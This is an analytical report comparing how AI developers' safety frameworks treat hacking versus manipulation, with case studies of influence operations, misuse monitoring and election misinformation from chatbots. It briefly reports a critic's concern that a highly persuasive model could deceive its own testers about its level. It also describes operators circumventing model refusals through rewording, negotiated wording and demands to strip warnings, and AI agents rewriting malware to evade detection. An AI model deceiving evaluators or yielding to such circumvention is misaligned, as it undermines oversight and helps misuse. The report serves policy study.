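A harm that can be estimated precisely may still be smaller than one that can't. Suppose a county expects a break-in to cost it between $90,000 and $110,000, and a false rumour about the vote to cost it between nothing and $1 million. If every figure in each range is equally likely, the rumour would cost $500,000 on average, five times as much as the break-in.

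Risk also depends on how many attackers try, how well their targets are defended and how much damage follows, none of which Zero Energy measures. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that in early November British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. But Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses were new and that the attackers relied largely on widely available hacking software and cheap models. So the harm officials had seen came from ordinary hacking done faster, not from the original research that made the Zero Energy result striking.

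A better argument for ranking intrusion first is that researchers have looked for large, lasting effects on belief in trials with tens of thousands of people, and have mostly found modest ones. These results are evidence that the risk is modest, and not only that it is hard to measure. But the trials usually covered a single conversation about politics, so they are much weaker evidence about an assistant that someone consults every day for years, or about a false story that reaches voters the night before an election.

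The fact that nobody can detect manipulation also doesn't show that it is a huge threat. To rank the risks of manipulation and system break-ins, a developer would need to estimate how often each kind of harm happens and how bad it is. Testing what a model can do provides only part of the information needed for either estimate.

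## Where do AI developers' safety frameworks place the two goals?

AI developers rank these risks in their safety frameworks, published documents that describe which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards or stop work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

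OpenAI has tracked hacking since its first framework in 2023. It also tracked persuasion but dropped it in 2025, then listed manipulation in a separate document in 2026.

A company can leave a goal uncovered for better or worse reasons. It may conflate the two goals by treating a safeguard for one as if it also served the other. It may neglect a goal by leaving it out without saying why. Or it may make a reasoned exclusion, leaving the goal out and giving a reason that others can check.

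### Hacking and persuasion side by side

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It rated each category on four levels, from Low to Critical, and applied the same rules to all of them (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI would release a model only if the model scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical. It would therefore have withheld a model that was too persuasive, just as it would have withheld one that was too good at hacking.

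OpenAI's definitions kept the two goals apart. Cybersecurity risk meant using a model to disrupt the "confidentiality, integrity, and/or availability of computer systems", the three properties in NIST's standards. Persuasion risk meant convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. The definition didn't require the persuasion to be dishonest, so a model that talked smokers into quitting could have scored as highly as one that talked them into a scam.

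For persuasion, the levels compared a model with human persuaders:

- Low: a low-quality article
- Medium: typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person
- High: a "country-wide change agent"
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest

OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce any amount of content at its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing, whereas people usually have to work hard to be very persuasive.

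This scale would be hard to apply now. The models that beat champion debaters in the 2026 trial are above Medium, since they were also far more persuasive than random members of the public. Under the 2023 rules, whether OpenAI could release them would have depended on whether they were as persuasive as a country-wide change agent, and the definition gives testers no way to find that out.

OpenAI also put tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. Social engineering means tricking people into giving up access or information, and it often leads to a break-in. The grouping mildly conflated the two goals, because one score covered both a way of attacking systems and an effect on public opinion. But it had a practical benefit, since a persuasion test could have covered the phishing that tests such as Zero Energy leave out.

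### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four categories with three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a route from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
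- Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm would be severe.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of 2021 or so.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

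OpenAI put some capabilities that miss these criteria on a second list, the Research Categories, and promised to develop better tests for them. It left persuasion off both lists because many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and because persuasion risks don't fit the criteria. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company would deal with these risks through its rules for how models behave, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before releasing them.

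OpenAI's framework still covered some deception, such as a model tricking an employee into revealing a password, but it didn't cover a model deceiving voters on a large scale. One of the Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy, covered a model that carries out something like a cyberattack without a human directing it, and included "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Persuasion probably passes "net new", because cost is part of that criterion and OpenAI's reason for tracking persuasion in 2023 was that it could be nearly free. Whether it passes "measurable" is doubtful, because researchers can measure how far a conversation moves an opinion, but the result doesn't closely track any severe harm. "Severe" is even harder to meet, since someone would have to explain how changed beliefs lead to thousands of deaths.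 The last criterion depends on whether people can undo what a persuasive model has done.

### Critics and defenders

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made the fullest objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He accepts that a company can reasonably leave a harm out of its framework if people can deal with it after it starts. But people whom a model has persuaded won't want to undo the effects, and they may stop others from doing so. A model at the old Critical level could presumably also convince its testers that it wasn't at that level. He argues that no response by society at large would cope with such a model, so OpenAI can't leave the problem to society.

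The argument holds for a model that powerful, but nothing in the trials suggests that one exists. Ten months after the debater trial, most of the models' effect had worn off, as one would expect if people can still change their minds back. These findings give OpenAI little support, though, because a framework of this kind is meant to prepare for future models. OpenAI set a Critical threshold for hacking in 2023, long before any model came near it.

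Mowshowitz also found only one technical ground for the exclusion, the criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's explanation points at least as much to severity, because the sentence that rules out persuasion also refers to its "specific definition of severe harms". If severity is the reason, critics need to show how persuasion could lead to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It isn't hard to imagine a model talking people out of vaccination during an epidemic, for example, but OpenAI can fairly ask critics to explain in some detail how such harm would occur, since it sets the same standard for other risks.

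Goldman and Kahn collected more varied reactions. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, mostly described the change, saying that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators or for its own usage rules. He added that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several think tanks, objected that persuasion can be extremely dangerous for some people, such as children or those who know little about AI. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that offers tools to fight AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

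Radsch's point shows that the severity test excludes some terrible harms. A model could ruin the lives of a few hundred vulnerable people and still fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says it works on many harms below this level by other means, so leaving them out of the framework doesn't prove that it ignores them.

Others thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion from its framework. A safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that persuasion was difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an otherwise critical review, agreed with the removal but expressed some concern about models' capacity for manipulation and deception. It argued that OpenAI had been measuring the wrong thing by focusing on whether a model changes people's views.

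That seems the best case for dropping the 2023 category, which lumped honest argument together with fraud and had no usable test for its higher levels. But these are reasons to replace the category with a better one, and OpenAI had just created a research list for risks that needed better tests. It put nuclear and radiological risks on that list, although it says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Difficulty of measurement didn't keep nuclear weapons off the list, so it shouldn't have kept manipulation off either. OpenAI had reasons for the exclusion, but they justify moving persuasion to the research list better than they justify removing it from both lists.

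### Manipulation returns in a legal document

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It covers four "systemic" risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and its examples include influence operations and election interference. This definition improves on the one from 2023 because "distortion" excludes honest argument.

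The older framework remains in force beside the new one, and OpenAI (2026) calls it "the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks. Manipulation appears in the new framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with the law, but not in the older one, which it wrote voluntarily. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI brought manipulation back because of the law.

The relevant law is mainly European. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code names the same four systemic risks as OpenAI's new framework. The code was still a draft in April 2025, when Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were worried about the latest version, which had made testing models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy voluntary instead of mandatory. By July OpenAI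 had committed to the code and Anthropic had said it would sign, while Meta had refused, citing legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*.

Companies' voluntary frameworks also served as a foundation for the EU and California rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI had made persuasion a tracked risk more than a year before the code was finished, so its framework may have influenced the requirement that the company later had to meet.

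OpenAI meets it rather thinly. For cyber offence, the new framework has three tiers. A first-tier model gives help comparable to public resources, or assists attacks that use known methods. A second-tier model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. The third tier repeats the 2025 framework's Critical definition, which Astra met. For harmful manipulation, the framework has a heading and a sentence that begins "This risk tier", but it doesn't define a tier.

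OpenAI explains that its approach to manipulation is "exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is a reasonable choice for influence operations because they involve many accounts, which a pre-release test doesn't include. The case for relying on monitoring is weaker for a companion chatbot that pressures its users, because a developer could learn something useful from testing the model itself.

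OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", yet it wrote three of them, so the label doesn't explain the missing manipulation tiers either. OpenAI could have drafted three provisional tiers for manipulation. Even a plan that relies on monitoring needs to specify what findings would lead OpenAI to restrict a model.

The EU code also seems to require more. Signatories set "clear and measurable thresholds" for each systemic risk they identify, according to the text quoted in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI describes its document as a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU, so the full version may contain a threshold for manipulation. Judging by the public version, OpenAI made a reasoned decision to leave out pre-release tests,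 but the lack of any threshold for manipulation looks like neglect.

Six days after publishing the framework, OpenAI set out its public policy priorities (OpenAI, 2026). It put the security of frontier models under "Safety", and deepfakes and content provenance under "AI resilience in a changing world", next to education and workforce changes. This matches its 2025 position that false content is largely a problem for society to adapt to.

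### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks partly by the size of the harm. OpenAI describes them as including risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident.

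Suppose somebody uses a model to break into an electricity company's network and wreck 250 large transformers, which cost $5 million each to replace. This single incident causes $1.25 billion in damage, and investigators can trace the intrusion and add up the costs.

Suppose somebody uses the same model to spread false stories about vote counting for a year, and two million people stop trusting the count. Some of them give up voting, others threaten election clerks, and experienced clerks resign. Nobody has died, no property is damaged, and no single incident caused the loss of trust. The harm would reach $1 billion only if somebody valued each person's lost trust at $500, and accountants have no method for doing that. Under the test the harm is zero, though many people would think it worse than the loss of the transformers.

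The test covers sudden physical or financial damage, which a break-in can cause without first changing anyone's mind. Manipulation can also meet the test. If a fake evacuation notice sent drivers onto a flooded road and 60 of them drowned, the deaths would count. An intrusion that exposes data may fall well short, as would the breach that gave hackers access to the names and addresses of 40 million British voters, because the regulator found no direct harm from it.

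OpenAI's own 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold, starting at hundreds of billions of dollars. The transformer attack would meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. The legal document therefore covers smaller disasters as well as an extra kind of risk. The legal document's figures are also examples within a wider definition of "severe harm", so OpenAI could treat a manipulation campaign as severe without counting deaths or financial losses, but it hasn't said when it would.

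### Google DeepMind's two thresholds

Google DeepMind covers both risks in one document, its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Version 3.1, published on 17 April, sets one main threshold for cyberattacks and another for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Under Google's framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm "at severe scale". It reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, and if this would reasonably add to expected harm at the same scale. In both cases, Google compares the harm with a world without generative AI.

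Neither threshold contains a number, and Google doesn't give one for "severe". As written, the cyber threshold is no easier to apply than the manipulation threshold. It's also vaguer than OpenAI's, which describes what a model must be able to do. But the tests used with Google's thresholds give much clearer results for hacking than for manipulation.

OpenAI uses the word "exploratory" to explain why it has no manipulation threshold. Google has one but calls it "exploratory", and warns that research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage and that the threshold may change substantially. Google still applies its usual process to exploratory thresholds. It runs "early warning" tests, sets an alert level slightly below the threshold, and prepares a response if a model reaches that level.

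Google's threshold requires beliefs to change "over the course of interactions with the model". This covers a chatbot that changes its user's beliefs, but does not clearly cover a model that writes a thousand fake news articles for people who never talk to it. The fake accuser in the Texas race, for example, reached most voters as a video on X. Google gives no reason for this limit, which may be an accident of drafting, so it counts as neglect.

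Version 3.1 also introduced a lower type of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for CBRN and one for models that could undermine human control, but none for hacking or manipulation, though it says it may add more. Most of the election cases from 2026 would probably fall in that lower range if they counted at all. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member praised the lower thresholds for addressing risks before they become severe, but complained that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgement with little outside scrutiny.

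### What the security level protects

Google's tables pair each threshold with a recommended level of security for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The recommendation for both cyber and manipulation is "Security Level 2+". This level starts from the second level of a scale published by RAND, a US research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal groups. The extra measures may include background checks, round-the-clock searches for intruders, and reviews of the training data for signs of tampering.

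Theft of a model's weights matters for both risks. Somebody who steals them can run the model on other computers, where Google can't monitor it, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. A developer's safeguards against manipulation only work while the developer controls the model, so system security protects information integrity here, even though securing a model doesn't make it more honest.

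Weight security protects only against theft and tampering. A campaign could pay for access to Gemini and use it to frighten pensioners without stealing or altering the weights. A company that treated weight security as its whole answer to manipulation would be conflating system security with information integrity.

Google avoids this mistake by requiring separate safeguards for deployment. When a model reaches either threshold, the company has to develop measures against misuse, which may include extra safety training, monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks. It then tests these measures and writes a "safety case", an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before the model goes to outside customers.

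These measures are the same for hacking and manipulation, but some probably suit hacking better. For example, checking identities deters a criminal who wants to stay anonymous, but does less against a political group that is willing to give its name and thinks its methods are legitimate.

Google also explains why it doesn't recommend stronger security. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model. It says harm from manipulation would come more slowly and that "social defenses" could work. OpenAI gave a similar reason for removing persuasion as a category, whereas Google uses the argument to choose a level of protection. For a model that could fully automate AI research, by contrast, Google recommends Security Level 4.

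Another provision could weaken the manipulation threshold in practice. When Google judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they're similarly capable and have few safeguards, one more such model adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single company, but in the 2025 British trial, researchers trained a small open model to match an earlier GPT-4o at persuasion. By the time Google's model reached the threshold, free models might already have reached it too. Google makes a related point about security, saying that its recommended levels would be of limited use unless the whole field adopted them.

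### Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic, like OpenAI, now has one voluntary framework and one to meet legal requirements. The voluntary one is the Responsible Scaling Policy (2026). Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, centres on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. An earlier version, adopted in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), tied stronger safeguards to capabilities such as helping with CBRN weapons and doing AI research autonomously.

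Anthropic's legal framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers harmful manipulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the California law. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the framework as also covering cyber offence, CBRN threats, and sabotage and loss of control, with a tiered system for evaluating models against each category. If the tiers for manipulation are as specific as those for hacking, Anthropic has done what OpenAI said it wasn't ready to do.

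The GovAI staff member who reviewed Google's framework thinks the split into two documents was unnecessary. The split makes manipulation easy to leave out of revisions, because manipulation appears only in the legal document, and OpenAI means the voluntary one when it says it will "evolve" its framework.

OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category was unusual. When OpenAI dropped it, Mowshowitz wrote that persuasion was already missing from similar frameworks at other developers. OpenAI said Meta's framework had partly inspired its five criteria, and Mowshowitz traces one of them, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, to Meta.

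Meta and xAI issued new versions of their frameworks on 14 July and 20 August 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). Meta's refusal to sign the EU code removed one reason to add manipulation to its framework, although the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Microsoft was likely to sign, according to PPC Land. Signatories also promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and the computers that run them, so the code covers both the security of a company's systems and the protection of people its models might mislead.

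### The thresholds compared

The table shows what OpenAI and Google DeepMind commit to in each domain. Each gap is a "conflation", "neglect" or "reasoned exclusion", as defined above.

| Framework and domain | Threshold | Test | Required action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, cybersecurity | High: builds valuable exploits against hardened targets, or carries out a detailed attack plan, without human help | Evaluations with and without safeguards | No release above Medium, no further development at Critical | None |
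| OpenAI 2023, persuasion | High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Evaluations with and without safeguards | Same as for cybersecurity | Mild conflation with social engineering |
| OpenAI 2025, cybersecurity | High: automates attacks or the discovery of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems, or runs novel attacks | Automated evaluations, with expert studies where needed | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has set suitable standards | None |
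| OpenAI 2025, persuasion | None | None | None within the framework | Reasoned exclusion |
| OpenAI 2026, cyber offence | Three tiers | Evaluations before release | No release until safeguards make the risk acceptable | None |
| OpenAI 2026, harmful manipulation | None | Mainly monitoring after release | Same general rule, but no tier to trigger it | Reasoned exclusion of early tests, neglect of a threshold |
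| Google DeepMind 2026, cyber | Enough help with attacks to add severe harm | Early warning evaluations | Security Level 2+, deployment safeguards and a safety case | No lower threshold yet |
| Google DeepMind 2026, harmful manipulation | Changes beliefs and behaviour enough to add severe harm (exploratory) | Early warning evaluations | Same as for cyber | Neglect of mass-produced content |

None of these thresholds would cover a chatbot that mistakenly gives voters the wrong deadline. The companies justify this exclusion by saying that these documents are for the most serious harms and that other policies deal with the rest. But anyone who judged a company's work on information integrity by its safety framework would miss the errors that ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

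### What happened when a model reached a threshold

A case in August 2026 showed the difference a threshold makes. OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

OpenAI stopped slightly short of a full halt. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and an indefinite delay to its largest planned run. Some work on Astra met the new security requirements, while many other tasks stayed on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 percent to the computation needed for the activity it monitors. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first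 of its models to reach that level.

The threshold was one cause. Another was the breach of Hugging Face, which had come to light a few weeks earlier and had already led OpenAI to restrict its research systems. The threshold gave the company a published standard to act on and that outsiders could hold it to.

If OpenAI had instead found in August that Astra could move political opinions by 30 points and keep them there for a year, nothing in the 2025 framework would have required a pause. The legal framework has a general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk, so OpenAI could have held Astra back. But it would first have had to decide what "unacceptable" means for manipulation, when its model was already finished and competitors were about to release theirs.

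In the August announcement, OpenAI promised to revise the 2025 framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described those safeguards as model alignment, sandboxing (running the model in isolation), blocking and monitoring. The August announcement mentions deception and unauthorised access as forms of misaligned behaviour, but doesn't mention persuasion or influence operations.

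## What can misuse monitoring and content provenance do for each goal?

OpenAI deals with manipulation mainly by monitoring after release. It also monitors for hackers, as Anthropic and Google do. Content provenance, the other common tool, applies to pictures and videos instead of accounts. It uses signed records and watermarks to show where a picture or video came from.

### From a suspicious account to a public report

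Monitoring starts when software flags an account or somebody outside the company sends a tip. Investigators then read what the user asked for, look for related accounts and search the internet for the resulting content. If they find an operation, they ban the accounts, update their software to detect similar behaviour, and share technical details with other companies and sometimes the authorities. The most notable cases go into a public report.

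OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a typical case. Users who wrote in Russian and hid their location with VPNs had ChatGPT write social media posts and remove any clues that the writers were Russian. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. An article on migration was credited to an Australian professor of food science.

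ChatGPT hadn't written the articles or the institute's reports on individual countries, so the ban removed only a source of promotional posts. The exposure probably mattered more, because a few posts led OpenAI to the whole institute, and a journalist or student who looks it up can now find out what is wrong with it.

Operators often reveal themselves when they use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked it to polish work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case from October in which the operators mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Investigators can't count on such carelessness, especially now that the companies publish how they caught people.

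### An influence network and an espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that one threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including both influence operations and intrusions.

| | Influence network (GTG-54002) | Espionage campaign (GTG-20006) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | LKM Company, a French advertising agency, for unknown customers | Russian-speaking operators, probably the state-linked group Midnight Blizzard |
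| **What Claude did** | Wrote articles and rewrote real ones with a political slant | Helped build malware, run phishing, break into networks and sort stolen data |
| **Size** | About 70 fake news sites and 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| **Known result** | Little sign of real readers | Email records from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
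| **What a ban leaves behind** | The published articles | The stolen data and any malware already installed |

The French network had no fixed politics and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Investigators noticed that several sites had published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The sites also shared hosting, which let Anthropic connect them to one Claude account.

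The Russian-speaking operators had automated much of their work. When security software recognised their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it went undetected. They also compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices.

Investigators in both kinds of case look for hidden locations, bursts of newly registered web addresses, shared servers and the same instructions reused across many sessions. They also ban accounts and publish web addresses that other companies can block. This overlap supports having one team do both jobs.

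Success is much easier to measure for the intrusion than for the fake sites. Investigators can list the organisations that lost data, and each one can reset its passwords and search its network. In a separate set of data thefts, Anthropic contacted victims to help them recover. Investigators have no such list of people who believed an article on one of the 70 fake sites, so they can't send those people a correction.

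Anthropic says it stopped the French network before it could build an audience. But the articles that exposed the network appeared on 11 September 2025, so it ran for at least eleven weeks before the earliest possible date of a ban in this report. In that time it published thousands of articles that hardly anyone read, so it was already failing before the ban, though the ban may have prevented later growth.

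Security work also offers a remedy that doesn't depend on catching the user. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. Google said that for the first time it had found an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI, and that finding it early may have prevented a large attack. Once a software maker patches a flaw, the exploit stops working on every updated computer, whichever model helped to write it. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3 percent of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker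 risk model* (2026). These totals can't show whether influence operations or cyberattacks are the bigger problem, because one operation can use dozens of accounts and both figures count only the misuse that was caught.

### Rating how far an operation spread

OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published in 2020. The scale has six categories, based on how far content travels from where the operators first posted it.

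| Category | What it means | Example from 2026 | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | – | – |
| 2 | It appears on several platforms without reaching real communities, or spreads on just one | The French network | Anthropic |
| 3 | It appears on several platforms and reaches some real audiences | The Burke Institute, at the lower end | OpenAI |
| 4 | Media outlets outside social media carry it | Pro-Russian scripts for a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic |
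| 5 | Prominent people amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America | OpenAI |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or a risk of violence | – | – |

The Category 5 case is the first that OpenAI has disrupted at that level. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators set up a fake research centre, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators also had ChatGPT write fake leaked documents. Bot Mutiny reports that they claimed to have emailed schools in Lima in the name of a Peruvian education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles detest. Peruvian and Polish newspapers covered the story, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament.

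The press coverage is solid evidence of reach because anyone can look it up. The operators' own claims are much weaker evidence. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to please whoever read their reports. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't verify the view counts reported by a Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia. The company's software showed millions of views for one official's account, but the company also offered to create artificial views.

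Developers don't always apply the scale consistently. In Bangladesh, somebody used Claude to invent at least 300 news stories for livestreams supporting the Awami League, which had lost power. Anthropic rated the operation Category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they had spread beyond those channels. OpenAI's definition of Category 3 requires some sign of a real audience, so the operation looks more like Category 2 under that definition.

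Like the severity scale in the EU's 2022 study, the Breakout Scale doesn't measure belief. A daily radio broadcast can reach Category 4 even if every listener distrusts the station. The scale is useful for deciding which operations to investigate first, but not whether a model has become too persuasive.

### What monitoring misses

A developer can see little beyond what its own model produces. Anthropic says it can often spot an influence operation while the operators are still building it, but can no longer see the operation once it goes live. The company then depends on social media companies, journalists and researchers to learn what happened.

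Operators also spread their work over several tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator that used more than one company's models. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image descriptions and probably took them to another model, because Claude couldn't make pictures. Each company sees only part of the operation, and that part may look fairly harmless by itself.

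Monitoring is weaker for both goals when people use open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no accounts to ban or conversations to check. Banned users can also return under new accounts. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects the people behind the operation to open more.

Stolen access is another gap, which better system security would help to close. A French-speaking hacker spent a month attacking political parties, media and think tanks using other customers' stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model. His activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. He got into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine that could look up the names of people linked to a political movement. If those customers had protected their keys, he would have had to use his own account,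 which investigators could have traced more easily.

Much persuasion isn't misuse, so nobody monitors for it. A campaign can openly use a chatbot to argue for a higher minimum wage, and a developer that wanted to stop it would have to decide which political arguments its customers may make. Companies have set different limits. OpenAI's usage rules of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying as well as election interference. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban that year but kept its rules against deception and the targeting of voters.

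Misuse monitoring also can't find a chatbot's own mistakes. If a voter asks for a registration deadline and the chatbot gives the wrong date, the voter has done nothing suspicious for the monitoring to flag.

### Wrong answers and refused requests

Just before the 2026 midterms, researchers for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results, which NPR first reported.

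| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated answers about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Answers with errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline | 5.9% |
| Claude's wrong or outdated answers | One in three |
| Copilot's wrong or outdated answers | One in four |
| ChatGPT's wrong or outdated answers | One in ten |

In one example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who trusted them could have missed the chance to vote. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

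The differences between chatbots suggest that developers can fix many of these errors. On 20 October, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now used data from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles voting information with state and local officials. Some of the tested answers may predate that change.

These figures measure accuracy, not whether a chatbot would refuse someone who asked for a false deadline to send to voters. NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, and four gave it lists of candidates to vote for. McQue (2026) warned in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. But a recommendation isn't a falsehood, so NPR's test doesn't measure refusal of false content either.

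The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, a well-known refusal test from the 2024 campaign, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators, including Midjourney and ChatGPT Plus. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of the 160 attempts, or about 66 images. Some of these images could have supported false claims of fraud. Those generators are long out of date, so the rate isn't a good estimate for 2026.

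Threat reports describe actual cases of models refusing requests, but they don't give refusal rates. ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic describes Claude refusing to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them.

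Both episodes show the limits of refusal as well. The user in the Chinese case also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert operations. In the Central African case, the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude recognised a document for the Malaysian operation as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. In another case, Claude marked claims as unverified, and a user linked to Russian state media told it to remove the warnings. A test that ends at the first refusal would miss all of this. Testers should also try a reworded request, and check whether the model keeps its warnings when a user objects to them.

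### How a signed record works

Refusals and bans are meant to stop people from making false content. Content provenance helps people judge content that already exists. The main standard comes from C2PA, a group of technology and media organisations, and its records are called Content Credentials. They work roughly like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made the file. The record may include the time, the device and whether AI was involved.
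2. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel would normally produce a different hash.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. If somebody edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record and links it to the earlier one. This builds up an edit history.
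5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the signed one and checks whether it trusts the certificate.

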